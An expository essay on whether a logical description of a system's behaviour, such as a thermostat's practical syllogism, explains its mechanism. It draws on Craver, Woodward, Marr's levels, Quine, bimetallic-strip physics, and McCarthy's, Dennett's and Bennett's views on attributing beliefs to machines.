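# Does a logical description of a system's behaviour explain its mechanism? The thermostat and other cases

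## What it means to describe, predict and explain a system

A household thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold. We can write this behaviour as a short argument: the room should be warm; it is cold; so heat it. Does that argument explain the thermostat's behaviour, or does it only describe behaviour that has a different explanation?

Philosophers call an argument of this kind, from a goal and a fact to an action, a practical syllogism. It is one sort of logical description, which is an account of a system's behaviour as propositions and the conclusions that follow from them. People give logical descriptions of all sorts of machines, from door locks to language models, and the descriptions are often accurate in the sense that the machine does what the argument concludes. This kind of accuracy leaves many questions about the system open, and explaining them requires a few concepts,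 most of them simple, from the philosophy of science and cognitive science (the study of minds as systems that process information).

### Summary, prediction, justification, production

A customer who has watched a supermarket cash register for a while can describe its behaviour by saying that it shows 7 when the cashier enters 3 and 4, 9 for 4 and 5, and so on. From that description she can predict that it will show 12 for 5 and 7 before she has seen it do so. The shop's owner can justify what the register does, because a shopper owes the price of each item and the register should therefore add the prices. A repairer can explain what produces the 7 by naming the switches that the keys close and describing what those switches do to the display. Much of the confusion between these accounts starts because all three people might say "it adds up the prices".

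It is often possible to predict something without explaining it. Carl Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* gives the examples of a barometer, which predicts fine weather, and a good model of a rooster's daily rhythm, which would predict the sunrise. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the positions of the planets in the night sky, but nobody now thinks that the circles are why the planets move. Summaries can also fail to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* notes that a field guide's entry for a bird can be correct in every detail without explaining anything a biologist wants to know about the species.

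A deduction can correctly predict an event without explaining it. Given a reliable regularity about barometers and weather, one can deduce tomorrow's sunshine from today's reading and rightly expect it, but the reading does not explain the sunshine. This is a problem for Carl Hempel's older view that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and particular circumstances. On that view, a syllogism would look like a very good explanation. Woodward, in *Explanation*, traces part of the view's appeal to the idea that understanding an event involves seeing that it was to be expected, and the deduction shows this.

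James Woodward (1997) proposes that an explanation shows how the outcome depends on other things, so that someone who has it can say what would have happened had those things been different. An intervention tests for such dependence by changing one part or quantity from outside, while holding the rest fixed, to see whether the outcome changes. If somebody pushes a barometer's needle to "fair" with a finger, the rain continues, so the rain does not depend on the needle. Hitchcock and Woodward also require that any effect on the outcome come only through the thing changed. Carrying the barometer up a mountain would not meet this condition, because the climb lowers the needle and also takes the observer into worse weather. Nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention. According to Woodward (2000), the claimed relationship only has to describe correctly what would happen if someone did.

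This test can be passed to different degrees, and a practical syllogism passes it in part. The thermostat's syllogism, for example, correctly implies that the heating would have stayed off if the room had been warm. Craver accepts that summaries in general can answer some what-if questions, but he argues that an explanation covers more cases, including those where the summary breaks down. Someone with a complete table of the cash register's sums could say what it would show for any two prices, but not what it would show if coffee got into the wiring.

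### Mechanisms

Answering the coffee question requires knowing the mechanism, meaning the system's parts, what each does, and how they are arranged so that together they produce the behaviour. This wording follows *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which draws on neurobiology and molecular biology to define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing condition.

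Machamer and colleagues' standard example is one nerve cell signalling to another. The first cell releases transmitter molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing that cell's voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities. Organisation matters too, because the cells have to be close together and the steps have to happen in the right order and at the right speed. If the mechanism is drawn as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name that activity. Machamer and colleagues warn against thinking of mechanisms only as push-pull devices. They left open how far their analysis applies beyond biology, though they suspected that it might cover cognitive mechanisms.

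A claim about cause and effect can be correct without describing the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of a randomised trial, which may establish that a drug brings about recovery but leave its "mechanism of action" entirely unknown. The trial does explain something in Woodward's sense, because it shows that recovery depends on the drug, but it does not identify the steps between taking the drug and recovering.

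Not every part of a system belongs to the mechanism behind a given behaviour. The maker's badge is part of a cash register, but it does nothing when the register adds. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* sets out Craver's criterion for a working part, which is that it lies within the system, that intervening on it changes the behaviour of the whole, and that intervening on the behaviour of the whole changes the part. The same note reports an objection by Baumgartner and Casini (2017) that a part is not separate from the whole that contains it, so one cannot change either of them independently, as a proper intervention requires. The objection bears on how to state the criterion, and repairers can still find working parts by removing components to see what stops working.

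The case that Craver leans on most shows how far a description can go without reaching the mechanism. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. They worked on the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Their main equation adds up the currents that cross the cell's membrane, and its term for potassium is

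G_K · n⁴ · (V − V_K)

Here G_K is the membrane's maximum conductance for potassium, and the bracket is the difference between the voltage and the value at which potassium has no net flow. The variable n, which changes with voltage and time, sets how much of the conductance is available. Sodium has a similar term, with m³h in place of n⁴. Hodgkin and Huxley used these equations to derive the pulse's shape, speed and threshold, among other properties.

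They did have a physical picture in mind. Three "activation" molecules would have to move into place, and a blocking molecule would have to stay out of the way, before sodium could pass; m³h is then the probability of that combination. Yet they insisted that the success of the equations was no evidence for the picture. They had chosen the variables and the powers to fit the measured curves, and they thought that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the nerve's behaviour just as well. Only later did other researchers isolate the proteins that form channels through the membrane and work out how these open and close. (Parts of the equations turned out to correspond to features of the channels. Craver puts this down to luck.)

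Craver concludes that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations did not by themselves explain the action potential. Other philosophers think he asks for too much detail and that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on causal approaches describes this dispute as heated. We can accept Hodgkin and Huxley's own point without settling what "explain" means: a formula can give excellent predictions without being evidence for one particular account of how the parts work.

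Craver distinguishes how-possibly models, which describe a mechanism that would produce the right behaviour if it existed, from how-actually models, which describe the parts and activities that in fact produce it. For example, a slide rule uses logarithms to give the same products as a person with a pencil, but most people do not multiply that way. He also warns about filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which stand in for activities nobody has identified. These terms do harm only when people forget that they are placeholders.

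### Marr's three levels and the cash register

The owner who said that a cash register must add was stating a requirement, not summarising the register's behaviour or describing its mechanism. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires understanding it at three levels, and statements like the owner's belong to one of them. The cash register is Marr's own example.

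At the computational level the question is what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The "what" is addition, a mapping that takes the pair 3 and 4 to 7 whether one writes the numbers in Arabic numerals, in Roman numerals or in binary. For the "why", Marr turned to what shoppers expect of a bill:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying the something.
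- The order in which goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect the total either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

In mathematical terms, these are the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses. Marr says it is a theorem that they define addition, which is slightly too strong. A register that combined prices x and y by taking the cube root of x³ + y³ would obey all four rules, yet it would charge about 4.50 for items priced at 3 and 4. The rule about piles excludes this register only if we assume that two payments add up in the ordinary way, which already presupposes addition. This correction doesn't undermine Marr's strategy, which is to argue from what the task demands to the operation that suits it.

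A bare table of inputs and outputs lacks that argument. A list of every pair of prices up to a thousand, with their totals, would contain no reason why the answer to 3 and 4 should be 7 rather than 12. So an accurate record of behaviour, however long, is not enough for a description at Marr's first level. People often use "computational level" to mean "what goes in and what comes out", which leaves out the argument, half of what the term covers.

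Shoppers' expectations explain why engineers built a cash register that adds and why shops buy it, but they are not a cause inside the machine. No component of the register contains the rule about refunds. Given those expectations, addition would still be the right operation for the register even if its display were broken.

A description at the algorithmic level specifies the representations and the steps that turn input into output. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice of representation affects which tasks are easy. Powers of ten are easy to recognise in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. A designer who uses Arabic numerals might choose the addition method children learn at school, which adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. Other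 methods would give the same totals, and she might prefer one that is faster or copes better with small errors in the data.

The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. A register full of transistors can follow the same carrying method as a child adding with pencil and paper, though the two have nothing physical in common. Marr mentions a working machine that two programmers built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children, to run a standard method for never losing at tic-tac-toe. Craver uses a Tinkertoy player to make nearly the opposite point, that a diagram of its insides would not explain how human beings play the game.

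Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected. Knowing that a machine adds narrows down its method a little, and knowing the method narrows down the hardware a little, but many possibilities remain each time. He had learned this from his work with Tomaso Poggio. They proposed a method by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes, but experiments on perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it. They then proposed a second method and kept the same computational theory. Experimenters could distinguish the two methods by their failures but not by their correct answers on easy cases, because different algorithms go wrong in different ways when they are pushed to their limits or denied information they need.

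David Marr favoured the top level of his scheme. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone, since the shape of a wing makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. Researchers still use the scheme. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the systems behind chatbots, though how well it fits neural networks is open to dispute.

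### Fitting and guiding

The shop's owner and the repairer might agree that the register follows the rules of addition but mean different things by "follows". *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, by the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), illustrates the difference with an imagined case. Two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen, allow exactly the same sentences. One school in Denmark teaches English from the first grammar and another teaches it from the second, and all the boys end up sounding alike. A grammar fits speech that it describes truly, and guides speech that it helps to cause. Both grammars therefore fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who were taught it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides it, apart from a few remnants of schoolwork.

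Checking only whether the boys' spoken sentences were grammatical would therefore not reveal which school they went to. In the same sense, a falling stone fits the law of falling bodies without using the law to guide its motion.

For Quine, a rule guides behaviour only if the behaver knows the rule and can state it. He was suspicious of Noam Chomsky's view that speakers have one grammar rather than another "implicitly" in mind, and he wanted to know what observable difference that would make. According to King's *Quine and Chomsky*, the general consensus is that Chomsky answered him, though King disagrees. For machines, the useful part of Quine's condition is the part about causes, by which a rule guides behaviour if it is among the causes of that behaviour. Being able to state the rule is a separate matter, since a program can use a rule it has no means of printing, and a machine could presumably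 print a rule that plays no part in what it does.

Quine's worry about evidence is also easier to address with a machine than with a native speaker. If an engineer thinks a stored rule guides a program, she can change the rule, leave everything else alone and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

### What "the system reasons" can mean

Suppose someone says, "The thermostat reasons that the room is cold, so it turns on the heat." Statements of the form "the system reasons that P, so it does Q" are ambiguous, and their grammar does not resolve the ambiguity.

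The speaker may intend only to summarise what the device does, which is to turn on the heat when the room is cold. Observing the room's temperature and the heating is enough to check that. Or she may mean that turning on the heat in a cold room is the right thing for a device meant to keep the room warm. This claim about purpose belongs with Marr's "why", and checking it requires looking at what the owner wants and whether the action serves it, but hardly at the inside of the device. Or she may mean that the device has inner steps corresponding to the steps of the argument. Something inside it must then represent the room's being cold, something must serve as the goal, and the two together must cause the switching. If they do, changing the state that represents cold without changing the room should change what the device does.

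Whether a logical summary fits a system's behaviour, whether the system has a purpose, and whether it carries out the reasoning are separate questions. A puddle freezes when the temperature drops below zero, so "it reasons that it is below zero, so it freezes" is an accurate summary, but the freezing serves no purpose. A thermostat with a broken wire still has the purpose of keeping the room warm, although the logical summary no longer fits its behaviour. And a program might go through every step of the syllogism, conclude that it should turn on the heat, and send the command to an unplugged boiler, so the heat stays off.

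A logical description can be informative about a system's purpose even when the steps inside the system look nothing like logic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems such as logic and grammar help to characterise the problems a mind or neural network has to solve, which is Marr's computational level, while the processes that solve them, at the algorithmic level, are not themselves made of symbols. If this is right, a logical description of a network could be correct about its task but wrong about the steps it takes.

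The verb "reasons" may belong on Craver's list of filler terms. Someone who says that a machine reasons may have particular inner states in mind and be able to say how to test for them, or may only be using the word as a placeholder for an unspecified mechanism. Few people would dispute that the syllogism summarises what an ordinary wall thermostat does, or that the thermostat's purpose is to keep the room warm. Whether the thermostat also has inner steps that match the syllogism depends on what its bimetallic strip does as it cools.

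## The household thermostat: the syllogism and the bimetallic strip

Suppose an owner has set a thermostat to 20 °C and the room has cooled overnight to 17 °C. Written out in full, the practical syllogism for what happens next is:

1. The room should be at 20 °C or above.
2. The room is at 17 °C.
3. Running the furnace warms the room.
4. So run the furnace.

People usually leave out the premise about the furnace because it is obvious, but without it a cold room would be no reason to run the furnace. A companion argument covers the warm room. The room is already at 20 °C or above, and running the furnace would serve no purpose, so the furnace should stay off.

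Arguments of this form go back to Aristotle. In *On the Motion of Animals* he describes someone who needs a covering, notes that a coat is a covering, and makes a coat. He also compares animals' movements to those of automatic puppets, in which a tiny movement releases levers that strike twisted strings against one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), he explained what physically sets an animal going by saying that perceiving something pleasant or painful heats or chills the body, which starts a chain of processes that moves the limbs. So he gave the same movement both a reason and a physical cause, and he thought that an animal really had both, whereas for a thermostat only the physical cause is certain.

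### How the strip works the switch

Most materials lengthen slightly as they warm and shorten as they cool, some more than others. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Bimetallic strip*, brass lengthens by 18 or 19 millionths of its length for each degree of warming, and steel by about 11 to 12.5. Invar, an alloy of iron and nickel, lengthens by only 1 or 2 millionths. A bimetallic strip consists of two thin layers of different metals, bonded face to face so that neither can slide along the other. When a strip of brass and invar cools, the brass shrinks more, and the strip curves with the brass on the inside, where the path is shorter. Rowan University's *Bimetallic Strip & Thermostat* describes a classroom demonstration in which a strip of brass and steel curves towards the steel over a burner and towards the brass in liquid nitrogen.

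In a simple thermostat, the case holds one end of the strip still and leaves the other end free, close to an electrical contact. The cycle that Indiana Public Media (2019) describes for brass and iron works in the same way for brass and invar:

1. The room cools, and the strip cools with it.
2. The brass shrinks more than the invar, so the strip curves towards its brass side.
3. The free end touches the contact and completes a circuit.
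4. Current reaches the furnace's controls, and the furnace starts.
5. The room warms, and the strip warms with it.
6. The brass lengthens again, the strip straightens and pulls away from the contact, and the furnace stops.

Each step specifies a part and what it does, without relying on words like "detects" or "decides", which Craver would call filler.

Household thermostats usually have a coiled strip. A coil fits a longer strip into a small case, and a longer strip is more sensitive, according to EBSCO. In some, the coil tilts a small mercury switch instead of touching a contact. These differences don't affect the argument, and a straight strip makes the calculations easier.

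### Turning a distance into a temperature

In 1925 the engineer Stephen Timoshenko worked out how much a bimetallic strip curves. For two layers of equal thickness and equal stiffness, his result is

curvature = 1.5 × (difference in expansion coefficients) × (temperature change) / (total thickness)

A metal's expansion coefficient is the fraction by which it lengthens per degree of warming. The strip's curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle it would form if it continued all the way round.

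The 1.5 in the formula depends on how the strip absorbs the mismatch in length between its layers. In a curved strip, the middle of the outer layer is half the strip's thickness further from the centre of the circle than the middle of the inner layer, so it follows a longer arc. If curving absorbed the whole mismatch, the formula would have 2 instead of 1.5. But as the strip cools, the invar also keeps the brass slightly stretched and the brass squeezes the invar, which absorbs a quarter of the mismatch. Curving absorbs the other three-quarters, and three-quarters of 2 is 1.5.

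Real metals differ in stiffness. The more general formula in DoITPoMS's *The bi-material strip*, a teaching page from Cambridge, implies that making one layer twice as stiff as the other reduces the curvature by only about 3%.

For a gentle curve, the free end moves sideways by about

tip movement = curvature × length² / 2

In a strip of brass and invar 100 mm long and 0.5 mm thick, the two metals' expansion coefficients differ by about 18 millionths per degree. One degree of cooling gives a curvature of 1.5 × 0.000018 / 0.0005, or 0.054 per metre, so the tip moves 0.054 × 0.1² / 2 metres, or about 0.27 mm. A rule of thumb in the Engineering ToolBox's *Bimetallic strips*, using a typical constant for strips of this kind, gives 0.28 mm.

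A movement of a quarter of a millimetre is easy to see and enough to work a switch. If the two layers were not bonded, their changes in length per degree would differ by less than two thousandths of a millimetre. Manufacturers bond them because this makes the movement about 150 times larger.

The owner sets the temperature by changing the gap between the tip and the contact. Suppose that the strip is straight at 25 °C and that the contact is then 1.35 mm from the tip. The tip has to cover five lots of 0.27 mm to reach it, so it arrives after five degrees of cooling, at 20 °C. To start the furnace at 22 °C instead, the owner turns a screw that brings the contact 0.54 mm nearer. The remaining 0.81 mm takes three degrees. If the screw advances half a millimetre per turn, a full turn changes the set point by a little under two degrees. (Real thermostats stop the furnace at a slightly higher temperature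 than the one at which they start it, a difference that these sums ignore.)

The manufacturer works out which temperature matches each position of the screw and prints the numbers on a dial. Only people use those numbers. If someone took the dial off and put it back slightly rotated, so that the pointer showed 21 instead of 20, the furnace would still start at 20 °C. Moving the contact but not the dial would change the temperature at which the furnace starts.

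### Five changes to the thermostat

On an ordinary cold morning, the syllogism and the strip account (the six steps together with the measurements) give the same prediction, so watching the furnace start would not show what one account has that the other lacks. The difference appears when something is changed. Each change in the table starts from the thermostat just described, with the strip straight at 25 °C and the contact 1.35 mm away.

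| Change | What the syllogism predicts | What the strip account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The owner moves the set point from 20 °C to 22 °C | The furnace starts at 22 °C. Correct. | The contact is 0.54 mm nearer, so the tip reaches it at 22 °C. Correct. |
| Someone puts a lamp beside the strip, which warms it to 23 °C while the room is at 17 °C | The room is too cold, so the furnace runs. Wrong. | The tip is 0.81 mm short of the contact, so the furnace stays off. Correct. |
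| The contacts weld shut | The furnace stops once the room reaches 20 °C. Wrong. | The tip cannot pull away, so current keeps flowing and the room overheats. Correct. |
| A repairer fits a strip twice as thick and leaves the contact where it was | The furnace starts at 20 °C. Wrong. | The tip moves half as far per degree, so the furnace starts at 15 °C. Correct. |
| A repairer replaces the strip with an electronic sensor, set to 20 °C | The furnace starts at 20 °C. Correct. | No prediction, because there is no strip. |

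Both accounts also correctly imply that a higher set point doesn't make the heater any hotter, since the furnace either runs or does not in the syllogism and the circuit is either open or closed in the mechanism. Many people get this wrong. Chemistry World's *Making thermostats possible* describes people who feel cold and turn the dial up to 27 °C to get more heat. A thermostat is only a switch, so the higher setting just keeps the heater on for longer.

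With the lamp nearby, the syllogism gives the wrong answer because it is about the temperature of the room, whereas the strip responds to the air immediately around it. This is why EBSCO warns against putting a thermostat near a heat register, the grille through which warm air enters a room. A defender of the syllogism could get the right answer by changing the premise from "the room is at 17 °C" to "the thermostat takes the room to be at 23 °C". But she would know to write 23 only because she already knew that the thermostat responds to its strip's temperature.

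Some thermostats deliberately include a heat source that acts like the lamp. UC Santa Barbara describes a short wire called an anticipator, which carries the furnace's control current and gently warms the strip while the furnace runs. This makes the strip warmer than the room, so it pulls away a little early and keeps the room from overshooting the set point. The furnace therefore stops while the room is still slightly too cold, and the syllogism is slightly wrong even when everything works. A premise about overshooting would correctly describe why the engineers put the wire there, but someone who had only the original syllogism would have no reason to add one.

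The welded contacts are a problem for Timoshenko's formula, which describes one part of the thermostat, as well as for the syllogism, which summarises the behaviour of the whole system. The formula holds only if the tip is free to move, so anyone who applied it blindly would expect the tip to back away from the contact as the room warmed. The correct prediction comes from knowing how the parts connect. The weld holds the tip in place, so the circuit stays closed and the furnace keeps running.

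However, the strip account does not explain why the weld is a fault. The same physical laws govern current through a weld and through a clean contact, and nothing in the physics of brass and invar makes a room at 30 °C worse than one at 20 °C. The weld is a fault because the room should be at 20 °C and the furnace should therefore have stopped, a standard that comes from the first premise of the syllogism. So although the syllogism gives the wrong prediction here, a repairer still needs something like it to recognise the fault.

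With the thicker strip, the tip moves 0.135 mm per degree and takes ten degrees to cover 1.35 mm, so the furnace starts at 15 °C while the dial still shows 20. The repairer can correct this by moving the contact to 0.675 mm from the tip. The furnace then starts at 20 °C, and the syllogism is accurate again. Thickness makes no difference to the syllogism as long as somebody adjusts the other parts to compensate.

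Replacing the sensor can change the mechanism even further, since only the switching of the furnace has to remain. According to IEEE's *Thermostats*, an electronic thermostat usually measures temperature with a component such as a thermistor, whose electrical resistance changes as it warms. A comparator circuit or a small computer compares the reading with the set point, and its output drives a switch. Brass, invar and curvature are now irrelevant, but a cold room still leads to heating, so the syllogism describes the new thermostat as well as it described the old one.

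The number of correct answers in each column means little, because it depends on which changes one picks. Including more faults would favour the strip account, while more replacement sensors would favour the syllogism. There are also accounts in between. "The furnace runs when the sensor is colder than the set point" includes just enough of the mechanism to be correct about the lamp and the electronic sensor, but it does not cover the weld.

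Knowing everything about the strip would not tell anyone what the thermostat is for. According to Chemistry World, the eighteenth-century clockmaker John Harrison used strips of brass and steel to keep his clocks accurate as the temperature changed. Bimetallic switches also turn off kettles and coffee makers. The same physics applies in all of them, so to learn that this strip is there to keep a room warm, one has to look at the furnace, the room and the people who live in it.

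### The thermostat on Marr's levels

At Marr's computational level, a description of the thermostat covers what it computes and why. It takes two temperatures, the room's and the set point, and outputs "on" if the room is colder than the set point and "off" if it is not. It does this because the people in the house want the room at the set point, and a furnace can replace the heat that a cold room has lost. The syllogism includes both the "what" and the "why", which comes from its premises about how warm the room should be and what the furnace does.

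The syllogism still applied after the sensor changed because this level of description depends very little on the parts. Marr gives a similar case from vision, in which a silicon chip filters an image roughly as he believed a piece of retina does.

The metals, the contact and the wires belong to the implementation level, together with Timoshenko's formula, the weld and the thickness of the strip.

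The algorithmic level is harder to specify. One could describe a one-step algorithm in which the strip's curve represents the temperature, the contact's position represents the set point, and the device compares the two by letting the strip and contact touch. *Where's the Algorithm?* (2020) argues that an algorithm usually has a list of instructions and something that carries them out, as a recipe has a cook. One can write such a list for a thermostat (check the temperature; if it is fine, go back and check again), but a mechanical thermostat doesn't go through this loop. According to the essay, it operates "in virtue of what it is". Its strip moves as the temperature changes, with no separate steps of checking and waiting.

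An electronic thermostat with a small computer may well run a loop of instructions. It can store the number 20 in memory, read the sensor, subtract, and jump to one instruction or another depending on the result. It has the same description at the computational level as the bimetallic thermostat, but a list of instructions accurately describes the internal mechanism of only the electronic one.

### Looking for the premises inside the device

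If the syllogism lists the steps inside the mechanical thermostat, each premise must correspond to something in the device, and so must the step of drawing the conclusion.

Nothing in the thermostat corresponds to the premise that running the furnace warms the room. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat's wires to an air conditioner by mistake. In a cold room the strip touches the contact, the air conditioner starts, the room gets colder, and the strip presses harder against the contact. The premise is now false of the machine the thermostat controls, but no part of the thermostat is in a different state because of that. Someone reasoning from the premise would turn the machine off after finding out that it was cooling the room.

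The room's temperature does have a counterpart, the curve of the strip. If someone pushes the tip against the contact in a warm room, the furnace starts, so the state of the strip affects the furnace even when the room's temperature does not change. The contact's position also affects when the furnace starts. It stays where the owner left it and is the nearest thing in the device to a stored goal. But the 1.35 mm gap that gives 20 °C with a thin strip gives 15 °C with a thick one, so the gap alone does not record the number 20.

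The digits in a computer's memory too mean nothing without circuits that read them, but an electronic thermostat has such circuits, and it can use the same stored 20 in more than one way, such as showing it on a screen or subtracting it from a reading. The contact of a mechanical thermostat only stops the tip at a certain point and completes a circuit there, and nothing else in the device reads its position.

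No process in the thermostat draws the conclusion either. The tip of the strip touches the contact and current flows. An inference is supposed to be more than one event causing another. If calling the touch "the room is too cold" and the current "so run the furnace" were enough to make this an inference, a light switch would also reason, from "someone has pressed the switch" to "so light the lamp". So the syllogism is false as an account of the thermostat's inner steps.

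The syllogism may not be an account of inner steps in people either. In *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, McGinn quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that Aristotle's account "describes an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". One of her examples is a man pumping water. If we ask why he is moving his arm, and then why he is doing that, the answers form an order of reasons that belongs to the description of what he is doing. He need not recite any premises to himself while he pumps. On this view, finding no premises inside a thermostat would not show that the syllogism was the wrong kind of description. It would leave open whose intentions the syllogism describes, though the owner who turned the dial is an obvious candidate.

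Some philosophers would still credit the thermostat with more than a light switch has, because its switching depends on both a part that varies with the temperature and a part that the owner has set. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that Fred Dretske treated the indicator of room temperature as the thermostat's counterpart of a belief and the desired temperature as its counterpart of a desire. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, went further and credited thermostats with three beliefs. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, rejects any such description when a single mechanical generalisation covers the same behaviour.

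## Whether beliefs and goals explain what a thermostat does

John McCarthy credited thermostats with three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also credited them with one goal, that the room should be OK. This is an intentional description, which describes behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. It claims more than the practical syllogism because it attributes the beliefs to the thermostat itself, whereas the syllogism's premises are about the room and the furnace and may belong to the owner. The philosophers who argue about this mostly agree on how a thermostat works, but disagree about what it takes to have a belief and whether mentioning beliefs adds anything for someone who already knows the mechanism.

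### McCarthy's belief predicate

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considered a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off at a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a thermostat set to 20 °C, B pairs its state at 18 °C with "the room is too cold", its state at 20 °C with "the room is OK" and its state at 22 °C with "the room is too hot".

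Whoever describes the machine chooses the language of these sentences, and McCarthy did not assume that the machine contains them. The structure of the sentence "the room is too cold", he wrote, is "a part of our language, not its". So he could accept that no part of a thermostat corresponds to a premise and still say that it has beliefs. (For programs that store sentences and infer from them, he hoped that B would pick out the stored sentences.)

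Anyone can pair a machine's states with sentences however they like, so McCarthy proposed criteria for judging a whole set of beliefs at once. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, include their own obvious consequences, and change sensibly as new observations come in. The machine should also tend to do what, according to its beliefs, will achieve its goals. If two sets of beliefs account for the behaviour equally well, the smaller one is better, so a stone gets no beliefs at all. He compared this to breaking a code, where a long message could in principle have two sensible decipherments but people almost never find a second one.

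The three beliefs do well on these criteria. They come from observation and lead to the right action, although McCarthy noted that the thermostat does no reasoning. He also admitted that nobody needs them to understand a simple thermostat. He had two arguments for ascribing them anyway, one about repairs and one about the variety of thermostats.

His argument about repairs came from his own house, where separate thermostats controlled the flow of hot water to the two floors and another controlled the water's temperature. When it became too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A stuck valve had prevented a controller from shutting off the hot water. Talk of beliefs helped to sort the possible faults, since a false belief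 points to a sensor, while a true belief followed by the wrong result points to something further along. But a plumber could sort them in the same way by asking whether the sensor or the valve was faulty.

McCarthy also imagined that someone had cut the wires between a thermostat and its furnace. He would still say that the thermostat knows the room is too cold, because a repairer could then leave the thermostat alone and look at the wiring. Beliefs can also be false, so we can describe the thermostat as wrongly believing that a cold room is warm when the lamp heats its strip. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. The warning probably helped some customers, but, as with the lamp, its writer first had to know what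 the control responds to.

McCarthy also argued that, across all possible thermostats, the beliefs vary less than the mechanisms that measure and represent the temperature. Like the syllogism, the beliefs stay the same when an electronic sensor replaces a bimetallic strip.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached similar conclusions by asking how people predict behaviour. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguishes three strategies. Someone who takes the physical stance works from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want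 given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do what those beliefs imply will further its goals.

Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity really has beliefs, and that there is nothing more to having them. One objection is that the strategy works on everything. For example, it correctly predicts that a lectern will stay put if we assume that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to match, so attributing them gave us no new predictions.

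The thermostat is a harder case for Dennett because the intentional strategy, which predicts a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it, helps some people more than others. Someone who knows nothing about bimetallic strips can use it to predict when the furnace will start, but an engineer doesn't need it. Dennett did not want a thing's beliefs to depend on who is looking at it. He discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians understand people as completely as engineers understand thermostats and can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. Dennett argues that these Martians could still miss a pattern. A broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors could have used different words or dialled with different fingers, and the effect on the market would have been about the same. The intentional description captures what these ways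 of placing the order have in common, and that pattern exists whether or not an observer needs it to make predictions.

A thermostat's behaviour has much less of a pattern to capture. Dennett first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, then says this is too generous, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same control device, connected to different equipment, could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. At most it believes that some thing, A, has too much of some property, F, and only its connections to the outside world make this a belief that a room is too cold.

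Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if told it is in Winnipeg in December. He also lets it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. A simple switch could control a water tank just as easily, but a state that responds to shivering and leads to fuel purchases could hardly be about the water in a tank. At some point we would say that the device has beliefs about heat and this room, though Dennett thinks there is "no magic moment" at which it acquires them.

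Dennett considers it beyond doubt that human behaviour has a pattern we can describe with beliefs and desires. He treats it as a further hypothesis that the brain produces this pattern through inner states with a similar structure, so that something in the hardware mirrors each inference. He thinks this hypothesis is probably true in some form but might be false. So even on his generous view of belief, someone could correctly ascribe beliefs to a machine and be wrong about its internal steps.

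### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett thinks Dennett attributes beliefs and goals to too many systems. We could say that a thermostat does what it can to keep a room near 68 °F (20 °C), or that its switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 °F and opens whenever it rises to 70 °F. The second description covers all the same behaviour without treating 68 °F as a goal, and a single kind of causal chain explains why it is true. Bennett argues that we should then reject the intentional account as false, however interesting it may be. His "unity condition" allows an account in terms of beliefs and goals only if the behaviour it covers "does not fall under any one mechanistic generalization".

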